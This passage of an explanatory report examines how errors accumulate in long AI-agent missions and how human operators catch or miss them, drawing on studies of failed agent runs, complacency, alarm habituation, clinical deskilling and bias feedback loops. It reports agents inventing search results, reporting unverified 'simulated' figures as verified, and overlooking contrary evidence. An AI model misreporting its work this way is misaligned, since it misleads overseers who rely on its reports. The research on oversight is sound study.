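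The duty to do everything feasible is open-ended. After any mistaken strike, somebody can name another check that would have caught the error, and it will often look feasible. The Minab finding is persuasive because satellite images had shown the school for years and the attack was planned. In harder cases, the duty could make every failure look like a breach, and no evidence could then show that a mission had failed without a breach.

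A convincing example would need rules precise enough to judge whether a step complies before the outcome is known, and a complete record of the mission, including design and staffing decisions made long before it began. Reviewers would judge each step without knowing how the mission ended, with records of successful missions mixed in so that they could not guess. If they found every step in a failed mission acceptable, and tests showed that every part had worked as specified, the only explanation left under the faulty-part view would be that the specification was wrong. Leveson's chemical reactor comes close, because the computer did what its programmers had been told to make it do. But writing those instructions was also a step, and nobody has asked reviewers who don't know about the accident whether they would have approved them.

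Experiments with software agents could come closest to meeting these conditions. Researchers can write the rules as automatic checks, record every action and restart a simulated mission from the same state. There would be strong evidence of a failure without a faulty step if the mission kept failing while every check passed, but succeeded when researchers changed only how the operator and agent exchanged information. They would have to set the checks before the first run, because after seeing a failure they can always add a rule that makes one of the steps a violation.

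## Do small errors accumulate or get corrected?

A mission with hundreds of steps will contain some errors, even if the people and agents are good at their jobs. Whether it fails depends on how many of them someone repairs in time and how the rest affect later steps.

### The simplest model

Take an agent that makes an error on each step with probability *e*, and a check, such as an operator's review, that immediately catches a share *d* of the errors. The chance of an uncaught error on any step is then *e*(1 − *d*), and the chance of completing *n* steps without one is (1 − *e*(1 − *d*))<sup>*n*</sup>. For an agent that errs on 1% of its steps, this gives:

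| Catch rate | Uncaught errors expected in 100 steps | Chance of 100 steps without one | Steps until that chance drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 37% | 69 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 50% | 99 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 82% | 347 |

If an agent errs on 1% of its steps and a check catches 80% of those errors, uncaught errors remain on 0.2% of steps. The chance of a run without uncaught errors then falls from 82% at 100 steps to 14% at 1,000. Raising the catch rate to 90% would halve the uncaught errors, but at any fixed catch rate below 100%, the chance of at least one uncaught error still grows with the length of the mission.

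The formula holds only if errors are independent, both rates stay constant, and a single uncaught error ruins the mission. Real missions can violate all three conditions. For example, the catch rate may fall as operators get used to an agent (see the next section).

### Errors that cluster and errors that spread

The formula can be too pessimistic when errors cluster. Suppose an agent never errs on the easy half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the hard half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but about 57% of its unchecked 100-step runs contain no error, compared with the 37% that the formula gives. The other runs contain more errors each, so an operator who can tell which tasks are hard should spend most of the checking time on those tasks.

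The formula also leaves out what happens between an error and the harm it causes. A wrong result may go into a plan or a summary, and later steps rely on it until somebody removes it or it causes a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models this by treating a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In the paper's illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing. Without repairs, about one run in ten survives 100 steps, compared with about six in ten if each step also has a 25% chance of removing the contamination.

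In this model, the catch rate is the share of errors that are repaired before they cause failure. With a 25% chance of repair and a 5% chance of failure on each step, that share is 25/30, or 83%. With this catch rate and the 3% error rate, the simple formula gives 61%, so it is still a fair approximation if *d* includes late repairs that still prevent failure. If the chance of failure on each step doubled to 10%, the same checking would catch only 71% of errors (25/35). An equally careful operator can therefore have a lower catch rate with a faster agent.

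It is harder to establish whether one error makes the next more likely, since hard tasks alone could explain the clusters of mistakes that Rahman and colleagues found. An experiment by Sinha and co-authors, which Wang, Wen and colleagues summarise, provides better evidence. The experimenters gave language models the knowledge and plan that a task required, then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. The models became less accurate on later steps, and task difficulty can't explain the drop because the experimenters inserted the errors themselves.

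### Imitation and unfamiliar situations

In robotics, an early mistake can in principle cause further damage by making later mistakes more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) studies agents that learn by copying an expert. For example, a program might learn to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to return from the edge. If the program makes a small mistake and drifts towards the edge, it has not learned how to recover and is more likely to make another mistake.

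In the worst case, the program gets every step wrong after its first error. If it errs with probability *e* in situations the expert would also have met, the chance that its first error comes at any given step is at most *e*. Over *n* steps, this adds up to at most roughly *en*²/2 errors, which grows with the square of the task's length. With an error rate of 1%, the worst case averages about 0.5 wrong steps in a 10-step task and 37 in a 100-step task. The longer task has about 70 times as many errors, rather than the 100 times that the square would give, because a program can't get more steps wrong than the task has. A program that recovered after each error would average only 0.1 errors in the 10-step task and 1 in the 100-step task.

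As a remedy, Ross and his co-authors proposed letting the program drive, having the expert say what to do in the situations it gets into, adding those answers to the training data, and training the program again. After enough rounds, the bound is roughly *u* × *n* × *e*, where *e* is the program's error rate in those situations and *u* is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In a kart-racing game, a program trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track however many laps it copied. With corrections, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

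If the expert can quickly undo any single mistake, *u* is small and the expected errors grow only in proportion to the task's length. If one action can do permanent damage, *u* can be as large as the task's length, and the expected errors can again grow with the square of that length. Corrective feedback therefore helps much less with an agent that deletes a production database than with one that drifts slightly off course.

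The quadratic result is an upper limit, and language-model agents need not come close to it. Developers first train these agents to imitate text, but often then train them on the agents' own attempts, which gives them some practice in recovering from errors. An operator's repair during a mission helps that mission, but unlike the expert's corrections in this method, it makes the agent better at the next one only if somebody uses it for training or adds it to the agent's instructions.

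### Where longer tasks break agents

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tested agents without human operators on tasks of increasing length. They defined a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need to complete it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website has a length of eight, however many actions a real agent takes. If they had counted the real agent's actions, retrying one easy step fifty times would have made a short task seem long. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by combining several independent tasks into one.

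The study covered more than 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models from 2025. The agents browsed websites, worked in an operating system, queried databases or moved objects as robots. The task length at which agents began to fail varied by type of task. An agent controlling a robot could reliably move one coloured cube but fail completely when a task needed three actions in sequence, while web agents could still handle a similar number of steps.

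The kind of failure also changed as tasks got longer, with planning errors and memory failures becoming dominant. A typical planning error is trying to stack blocks before clearing space for them, and a typical memory failure is forgetting a constraint from the original instruction. A language model assigned the failures to seven overlapping categories. In a pilot set of 40 runs, it agreed well with human labels (a kappa of 0.84), but the human annotators agreed less well with each other (0.61), so the categories leave some room for interpretation.

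Success rates can fall as tasks get longer even if one error doesn't lead to another. An agent that succeeds at 80% of single tasks will complete three independent ones in a row only 51% of the time. The change in the kinds of failure is better evidence that errors cause more errors, because if each kind occurred at a constant rate, their proportions would stay roughly the same. But longer tasks also require more planning and memory, which may explain part of the change.

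How far errors spread also depends on how soon they become visible. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that errors in software engineering surface quickly because programs can check the output. No comparable check can show whether a long plan was the best one, and an early error in the plan affects every later step. Results from coding agents may therefore be too optimistic a guide to missions such as planning a military campaign.

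The error rate also depends on the software around the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes longer tasks when that software is better. It leaves open whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be over long tasks.

### What happens to an error inside a failed run

Wang, Wen and colleagues had the language model Claude read 95 failed runs in full to find out where errors enter and why nobody removes them. The runs came from six systems in which several agents worked together on questions or programming tasks, again without human operators.

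Most errors started early in a run and didn't become visible until much later. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. The most common starting point was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information (42% of runs). In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never carried out.

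In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven of those. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged the problem but carried on. In one of the 19, an agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

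Detecting errors did not help much. Agents or tools responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

One agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Nobody restored the account's name. This case shows several of the seven ways Wang, Wen and colleagues describe errors persisting or spreading, although it is not one of the 95.

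The table shows how many of the 95 runs had each dynamic. The researchers recorded useful controls for each run rather than for each dynamic, so the last column is inferred from what the controls inspect.

| Dynamic | What happens | Runs | Control that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure | More steps give the same kind of error more chances to occur | 38 | A rule that stops a run making no progress |
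| Contamination | The agent keeps a wrong belief or result and reuses it | 74 | A recorded source for every stored fact, and a fresh check before using it |
| Drift | The run departs from a stated goal, plan or policy, gradually or suddenly | 36 | A task description that nobody can change during the run |
| Cascade | One error affects several later events | 23 | An independent check before one agent passes work to another |
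| External impact | The agent changes something outside itself that resetting the agent would not undo | 0 | A hold on outside actions until someone has checked them |
| Observability debt | The records lack the links needed to trace an error | 44 | Logs that connect each claim and action to its source |
| Resource exhaustion | The run uses up its time, money or steps | 18 | A budget, with a rule for stopping or asking for help |

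The figure for external impact is zero because hardly any action in the test environments touched a shared system, so it is not evidence that external impact is rare in real missions.

An independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored would have applied to the most runs (74%). A task description fixed at the start would have applied to 67%, and rechecking beliefs against the environment to 43%. Resetting the agent to the moment before its error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error after a reset.

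These percentages come from a language model's judgements of finished transcripts. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place, and no person has yet checked a sample of the labels. Some failures had a cause outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 long runs in one part of the larger collection, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given.

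The study's biggest limitation is that it covers only failed runs. If an agent noticed its error and recovered fully, the run usually succeeded and was left out, so the sample can't show how often agents correct themselves. Rahman and colleagues also labelled successful runs, which allows a rough estimate. Their annotators found a first mistake in about 780 runs that failed and in 343 that succeeded, so agents recovered in about 30% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake. This rate is per run, not per error, but it suggests that agents working alone are closer to the 30% row of the first table than to the 80% row.

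Agents also detect some errors much better than others. According to Wang, Wen and colleagues, the 2026 study *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that agents flagged an explicit error message from a tool in 91% of trials but flagged a wrong but plausible value in only 59%.

### What operators catch

People have similar trouble with errors that show no visible signs, and they often check for errors late. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that developers who used software agents in their work tried to prevent errors by setting limits and planning with the agent beforehand, and reviewed its work afterwards, but did little monitoring while it ran. In the three-state model, the operator's chance of repairing an error is then close to zero until the run ends, and the error can spread in the meantime.

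In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory study of which defects people caught in a coding agent's work. Each of the 36 participants had at least basic Python skills and completed six short programming tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail and a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

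Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for resolved ones, so a manager could not have used it to decide which work to check again. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

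The participants did not fail for lack of checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

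| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it by this route | 26 |

Participants resolved the other two defects by inspecting and editing the code directly. Correction failed most often before participants had useful evidence, when they repeated a supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. One participant said of the tests and the required check, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Five participants ran tests that exposed the defect but did not notice it, much as the agents in the failed runs overlooked evidence they already had.

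Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants resolved 28% in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. About the same number did extra checking in each round, but they recognised the defect more often in the second.

A visible failure may have made people more alert for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive.

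If an agent made a silent error on 1% of its steps and operators caught 39% of them, the formula would give a 54% chance of completing 100 steps without an uncaught error, compared with 37% without any checking. The 39% catch rate is specific to the tasks and conditions tested. Rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so a different choice of defects would have changed the average considerably. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, which gave participants more reason to be suspicious than an operator has when the agent is nearly always right. On the other hand, nothing serious depended on the code, and one participant said higher stakes would have led to more checking.

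### How much review a mission needs

Few organisations can have people check everything, so the share of errors caught also depends on whether the checked cases are the ones with errors. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 16 AI systems with 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence. The researchers accepted answers above a confidence threshold and counted the rest as sent to a human reviewer. They chose each system's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

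Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, humans had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4 therefore required 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases, despite its slightly higher accuracy.

The difference comes from how well each system's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. To leave a margin, Chatrath and colleagues aimed for 81% when choosing the thresholds. If they had picked cases for review at random, both systems would have needed review of roughly 48% of cases to reach that target. Picking cases by confidence reduced that share by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Sonnet 5. A system that is wrong slightly more often can therefore need less review if its confidence is lower when it is wrong.

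No human reviewer took part in this experiment. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of the cases sent to review would end with a correct answer, so under that assumption no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. The real share could be much lower. If reviewers repaired only 39% of errors, as in the coding study, and never changed a correct answer to a wrong one, reviewing every one of GPT-5.4's cases would raise its accuracy from 72.8% to only about 83%. Clinical auditors may well do better on clinical records, but until someone measures their performance, the review rates of 39.2% and 29.6% are useful for comparing the two systems but not for deciding how many reviewers to hire.

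## Do operators correct the agent or adapt to it?

The calculations in the previous section keep the catch rate constant, but people change how they work with a machine as they get used to it. An operator will catch more of an agent's errors over time if they learn where it tends to fail, and fewer if they learn that checking rarely finds anything.

The change is most dangerous when it reinforces itself. The table lists four feedback loops where this can happen. The time scales are rough, and only some come from measurements.

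| Loop | Chain of causes | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | The agent works reliably, so the operator checks less. She notices fewer errors, trusts the agent more and checks even less. | About 20 minutes in a laboratory, probably weeks at work |
| Habituation to alerts | Most alerts mean nothing, so the operator dismisses them unread. Nobody reports the useless ones, so designers leave them in. | Days to months |
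| Skill loss | The agent does the task, so the operator gets less practice and becomes worse at it. Working without the agent becomes harder, so she leaves more to it. | Months to years |
| Bias amplification | The agent learns from people's judgements and exaggerates a bias in them. Its users adopt some of that bias, and their judgements become its next data. | One session for a user, and as long as it takes to retrain the agent |

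### How checking less makes an agent look better

Suppose an agent makes exactly one error per shift, and the operator finds every error in the actions she checks. She notices an error every two shifts on average if she checks half of the actions, but only every ten shifts if she checks a tenth. The agent then seems nearly faultless, although it hasn't changed. She could correct for this by dividing the errors she notices per shift by the share of actions she checks, which gives one error per shift in both cases, but she has to keep track of that share.

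The loop speeds up as checking declines. An operator who checks half of the actions has only a 3% chance of getting through a week of five shifts without noticing an error (0.5<sup>5</sup>). The chance rises to 33% if she checks a fifth and 59% if she checks a tenth. If she checks less after weeks when she notices no errors, she will rarely cut back while she checks half of the actions, but she will cut back after most weeks once she checks a tenth.

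A more reliable agent puts even a careful operator at risk from the start. If the agent errs once in ten shifts and she checks half of its actions, she will find no errors in 77% of her five-shift weeks.

Checking a better agent less can still be sensible. If the operator checks half of the first agent's actions, one error gets through every two shifts. If she checks a tenth of the better agent's actions, one gets through about every eleven shifts, and she has far more time for other work. But the better agent may later get worse, perhaps because of a software update or an unfamiliar task. If it goes back to one error per shift while she still checks a tenth of its actions, she will miss nine errors on average before she notices one.

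### Experiments on complacency

The classic evidence comes from a flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults steer and manage fuel by hand while software watched four gauges for faults. The software corrected most of the 16 faults in each ten-minute period, and the participants had to spot the rest. For half of the participants, the software corrected the same number of faults in every period, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one period to the next.

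Both groups detected faults equally well when they did all the tasks by hand. With the software on, the group whose software varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults the software missed, while the group whose software had constant reliability kept catching few of them. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but didn't catch up.

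*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 participants, who probably included these 24. After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting faults when the software's reliability was constant than when it varied. When they only had to watch the gauges, they detected faults very efficiently in both conditions. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on other tasks competing for attention, as they normally do for an operator with other work.

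The results only partly fit the complacency loop. The 1992 report found no significant difference between participants whose software missed seven faults every ten minutes and those whose software missed two. If noticing errors kept people alert, the first group should have watched more closely. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people form an opinion of a machine early on and keep it as long as the machine behaves consistently. The simulation may have helped preserve that opinion by silently repairing any fault that a participant had not caught within ten seconds. The groups were also small, so a moderate effect of reliability could have gone undetected.

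The participants had practised for only ten minutes, and the software they used, which missed at least one fault in eight, was much less reliable than a modern autopilot. The experiments show that inattention can set in quickly, but not how much an experienced operator's checking will decline over a year.

People may also accept a machine's answers without long experience of it. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School call this *cognitive surrender* in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and let them consult a chatbot secretly set to give some wrong answers. Compared with people working without a chatbot, participants in the first of three experiments were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Immediate feedback and payment for correct answers improved performance,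 but the chatbot's wrong answers still reduced it.

Accepting advice from a usually accurate source is often reasonable, and people who can't solve a puzzle lose little by trying the chatbot's answer. The 15-point drop is more worrying because it means some people gave up answers they would have got right by themselves. But nothing serious depended on the puzzles, and the participants had no professional duty to check the chatbot's answers.

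### Alerts that operators learn to dismiss

Complacency makes people stop looking for errors, and habituation makes them ignore warnings they can see. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) identifies false alarms as a common reason people neglect automation, and attributes many of them to designers who don't consider how rare the danger is.

Suppose a monitor sounds an alarm in 95% of dangerous situations and 5% of safe ones, and one situation in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 1,000 situations, it will sound about 51 alarms, and only about one will be real. An operator who dismisses every alarm will be right 98% of the time and save a lot of effort. A software agent that asks for permission before every harmless action could teach its operator the same habit.

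The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, shows the danger of operators adapting to a machine's faults. It gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. According to Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation, the machine often stopped with an error code and let the operator resume treatment by pressing one key. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Most of the messages had nothing to do with patient safety, and an operator involved in one of the accidents said she had become insensitive to them.

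At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The screen showed that the patient had received much less radiation than prescribed, so the operator pressed the key to continue. But he had already received a huge overdose, and the machine gave him another as he tried to get up. The operator couldn't see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient died five months later.

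A software fault caused the first overdose, so habituation can explain only the second, and not fully. The operator's manual didn't explain the code, and the dose on the screen was too low, so an operator who read everything carefully might also have continued. The alerts were both frequent and uninformative, and nobody can tell from this case how much each problem contributed.

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes a similar problem in hospitals, where excessive or redundant warnings make staff less responsive to critical ones. The review covers many fields but adds no new measurements.

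### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Bainbridge argued that operators of automated plants would lose the skills they need in an emergency. Colonoscopy is a good test of this argument, because doctors do the same examination with and without AI and hospitals record the results. The doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while AI systems mark suspicious areas on the screen. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

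*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the system switched on automatically on some days and was off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

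The main weakness is that the centres' workload rose at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the busier schedule may have tired or hurried the doctors. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The records lacked a reason for the examination in 37% of cases.

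The examinations with AI make the result harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a higher rate than without AI in the same months but no higher than before AI was introduced. The published figures fit two explanations. Doctors may have lost skill, in which case introducing AI left patients no better off even in examinations that used it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case AI still helped, and the rates before and after its introduction aren't comparable.

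Even if the effect was real, three months is a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had practised for an average of 27.6 years. Osmani asks whether they had only changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without AI, and cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. Such a lapse would be closer to complacency than to skill loss, and a doctor could probably recover from it faster.

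van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". On their view, doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what a growth is. That could be a good exchange as long as the AI works, but the Polish study did not measure whether doctors got better at these other tasks. In a reply to their critics, Budzyń and two co-authors called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

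#### Two studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. It covered 5,013 examinations, many more than the Polish study. The two studies disagree even though Yuichi Mori worked on both. Instead of adenomas, the Norwegian study counted examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

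| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting level, after adjustment for differences between patients. The inexperienced doctors therefore showed no loss of skill, but they hadn't clearly learned from the AI either.

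This is good evidence against a large general loss, but it doesn't exclude a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. AI also didn't improve their detection, so they may never have relied on it enough to be much affected by its removal. Many of the extra growths that AI finds are tiny, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), so a count of polyps of at least 5 mm would miss any decline in doctors' ability to spot them.

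*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tracked doctors at one centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) reports that the study compared more than 4,700 matched cases and found no decline in examinations without AI. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved in the rooms without it. Skill loss is much easier to detect over three years than over three months. But the research team included developers of the AI system, and none of the doctors were beginners.

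Together, these studies suggest that rapid skill loss is probably not widespread among experienced doctors. They are weaker evidence about missions in which the agent does nearly everything. The Polish doctors still examined some patients without AI, and even with AI on, every doctor handled the instrument and watched the screen. A pilot who rarely flies by hand, or an analyst who no longer reads source documents, gets much less practice.

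### When people's judgements become the agent's data

Complacency, habituation and skill loss change the operator, while bias amplification changes both the operator and the agent. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested bias amplification in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). In one experiment, people judged whether the average expression in a group of faces was happy or sad, and they had a slight tendency to answer "sad". An algorithm trained on their answers developed a stronger tendency to do so, and new participants who saw the algorithm's answers then became more likely to answer "sad".

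The amplification was significantly greater than when people interacted only with each other. The algorithm's answers had less influence when the researchers told participants that the answers came from another person, according to The Debrief. Accurate algorithms improved people's judgements, so willingness to learn from a machine can help or harm people.

A simple model shows how a small bias could grow. Suppose an agent triples the bias in its data, and its users move a tenth of the way from their own judgement towards the agent's. A bias of 2 percentage points in the users becomes 6 points in the agent, which then raises the users' bias to 2.4 points. At that growth rate of 20% per round, the users' bias would exceed 12 points after ten rounds. But the bias shrinks if evidence from outside the loop removes more than a sixth of it in each round.

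The experiment with the faces covered one round, in which bias passed from people to the algorithm and then to other people. The algorithm was not retrained on the second group's answers, so the experiment supports each step but does not show how much the bias would grow over repeated rounds. Few missions resemble a laboratory task with ambiguous faces, since operators often learn later what was there, as a drone crew does when somebody visits the place it photographed.

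The loop is more plausible where outcomes rarely become known, as in much intelligence work. If nobody had reread the report on the Chinese ship, it might have stayed in the files as routine intelligence. A chatbot that later searched those files could have cited it as evidence about the same ship or the same shipping company. The chatbot would not need retraining to do this, because an agent that reads stored reports can pick up a mistake the same day it is filed.

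Dohnány and colleagues argue that chatbots and vulnerable users can reinforce each other's false beliefs over long conversations. They propose an explanation for psychological harm but do not test Glickman and Sharot's result again.

### Correcting the wrong agent

Operators who notice that something has gone wrong also have to work out which decision caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval battle game. The player decided every minute, for up to seven minutes, how to divide five aircraft between attack and defence. One AI adviser recommended how many to send on defence, and another how many to send on attack. The final score appeared only at the end, so the player couldn't easily tell which decisions had been good.

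Players did best when they sent defending aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended sending them immediately and all together. The timing of attacks mattered less. After a bad game, players who had attacked early, as the attack adviser recommended, often attacked later in the next game but kept the same, more harmful plan for defence.

Players also moved towards more cautious strategies after heavy losses (a score of −4 or worse) than after large wins (+4 or better). Milder losses and wins showed no significant difference. A series of small failures may therefore not prompt the correction that one large failure would.

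The evidence that players blamed the wrong adviser is indirect, because Parakh and Feigh inferred it from changes in play. Players could have delayed an attack just to keep aircraft in reserve. Some players who had followed the defence adviser's plan did change it after a bad game, so not all players failed to correct the adviser. The sample is also small for an analysis that divides games into six strategies and two outcomes.

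The game's design gave players another reason to misjudge the advisers. Parakh and Feigh used fully trained advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games. Scores were higher in the easy games, so a player who judged the advisers by results would have tended to trust the worse ones. The same can happen in real work if an organisation gives its best agent the hardest tasks and then compares failure rates.

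### When operators learn an agent's weak spots

Operators can also become better at correcting an agent. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had online workers identify defective objects in a simulated factory with the help of an AI adviser. The workers saw the result of each decision, and they learned when to overrule the adviser if its errors followed a simple, consistent rule, such as failing on one kind of object. They did worse when the rule was complicated or the errors were partly random. An agent that makes slightly more errors can therefore be the better partner if people can predict those errors.

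The other experiments suggest further conditions. In the flight simulation, participants watched the gauges well when they had no competing task, and those whose software had constant reliability improved once it had obviously stopped working. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study resolved more silent defects after seeing their first results. In the naval game, by contrast, players got one score for many decisions and often changed the wrong thing.

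Operators are therefore most likely to adjust how much they rely on the agent when they learn of an error soon after it happens, can trace it to a specific action by the agent, and have time to look for the next one. The agent's errors also have to keep occurring on the same kinds of tasks. An update can make an agent more accurate overall while shifting its errors to tasks that operators have learned not to check.

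Software work often meets these conditions, except when defects cause no visible errors. Intelligence analysis meets them less often because an analyst may never learn whether a ship carried what a chatbot claimed, and each undetected false answer will look to her like another success.

Visible errors can also lead people to overcorrect. Ahmed and colleagues note that some users reject an accurate system after seeing it fail once. In a mission, an operator could respond this way by doing a task by hand that the agent does better. Neither a fall nor a rise in trust is therefore, by itself, a sign of good calibration.

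An organisation can't tell which way its operators are changing by counting the errors they report. One reported error in ten shifts could come from an agent that errs every shift while the operator checks a tenth of its actions, or from an agent that errs every fifth shift while she checks half. Nine errors get through in the first case and one in the second. To tell these cases apart, the organisation also has to record the share of the agent's actions that operators check.

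## Can tests of the parts predict how the mission goes?

Before a hospital or an army puts an agent to work, it usually has scores from exams and exercises that show how well its people do the job, and benchmark scores that show how well the agent does it. Testing the people and the agent together takes longer and costs more, so it matters whether the separate scores already predict how the team will perform.

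Suppose half of a mission's cases are routine and half are hard. The person is better at the routine cases and the agent is better at the hard ones:

| | Routine cases | Hard cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Agent alone | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Pair, if the person's answer prevails on routine cases and the agent's on hard ones | 95% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Pair, if the agent's answer prevails on routine cases and the person's on hard ones | 70% | 60% | 65% |

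The last two rows describe the same person and the same agent, yet the results differ by 27.5 percentage points. An operator could easily get the worse result by accepting the agent's answers on routine cases, because they look too simple to need checking, and insisting on her own answers on hard cases, because more seems to depend on them.

The separate scores don't show how often the operator defers to the agent on each kind of case. If she accepts its answer on 30% of routine cases and 80% of hard ones, whether or not it is right, the pair will score 87.5% on routine cases and 84% on hard ones, or about 86% overall. But measuring those rates requires showing her the agent's answers, which is already a small joint test.

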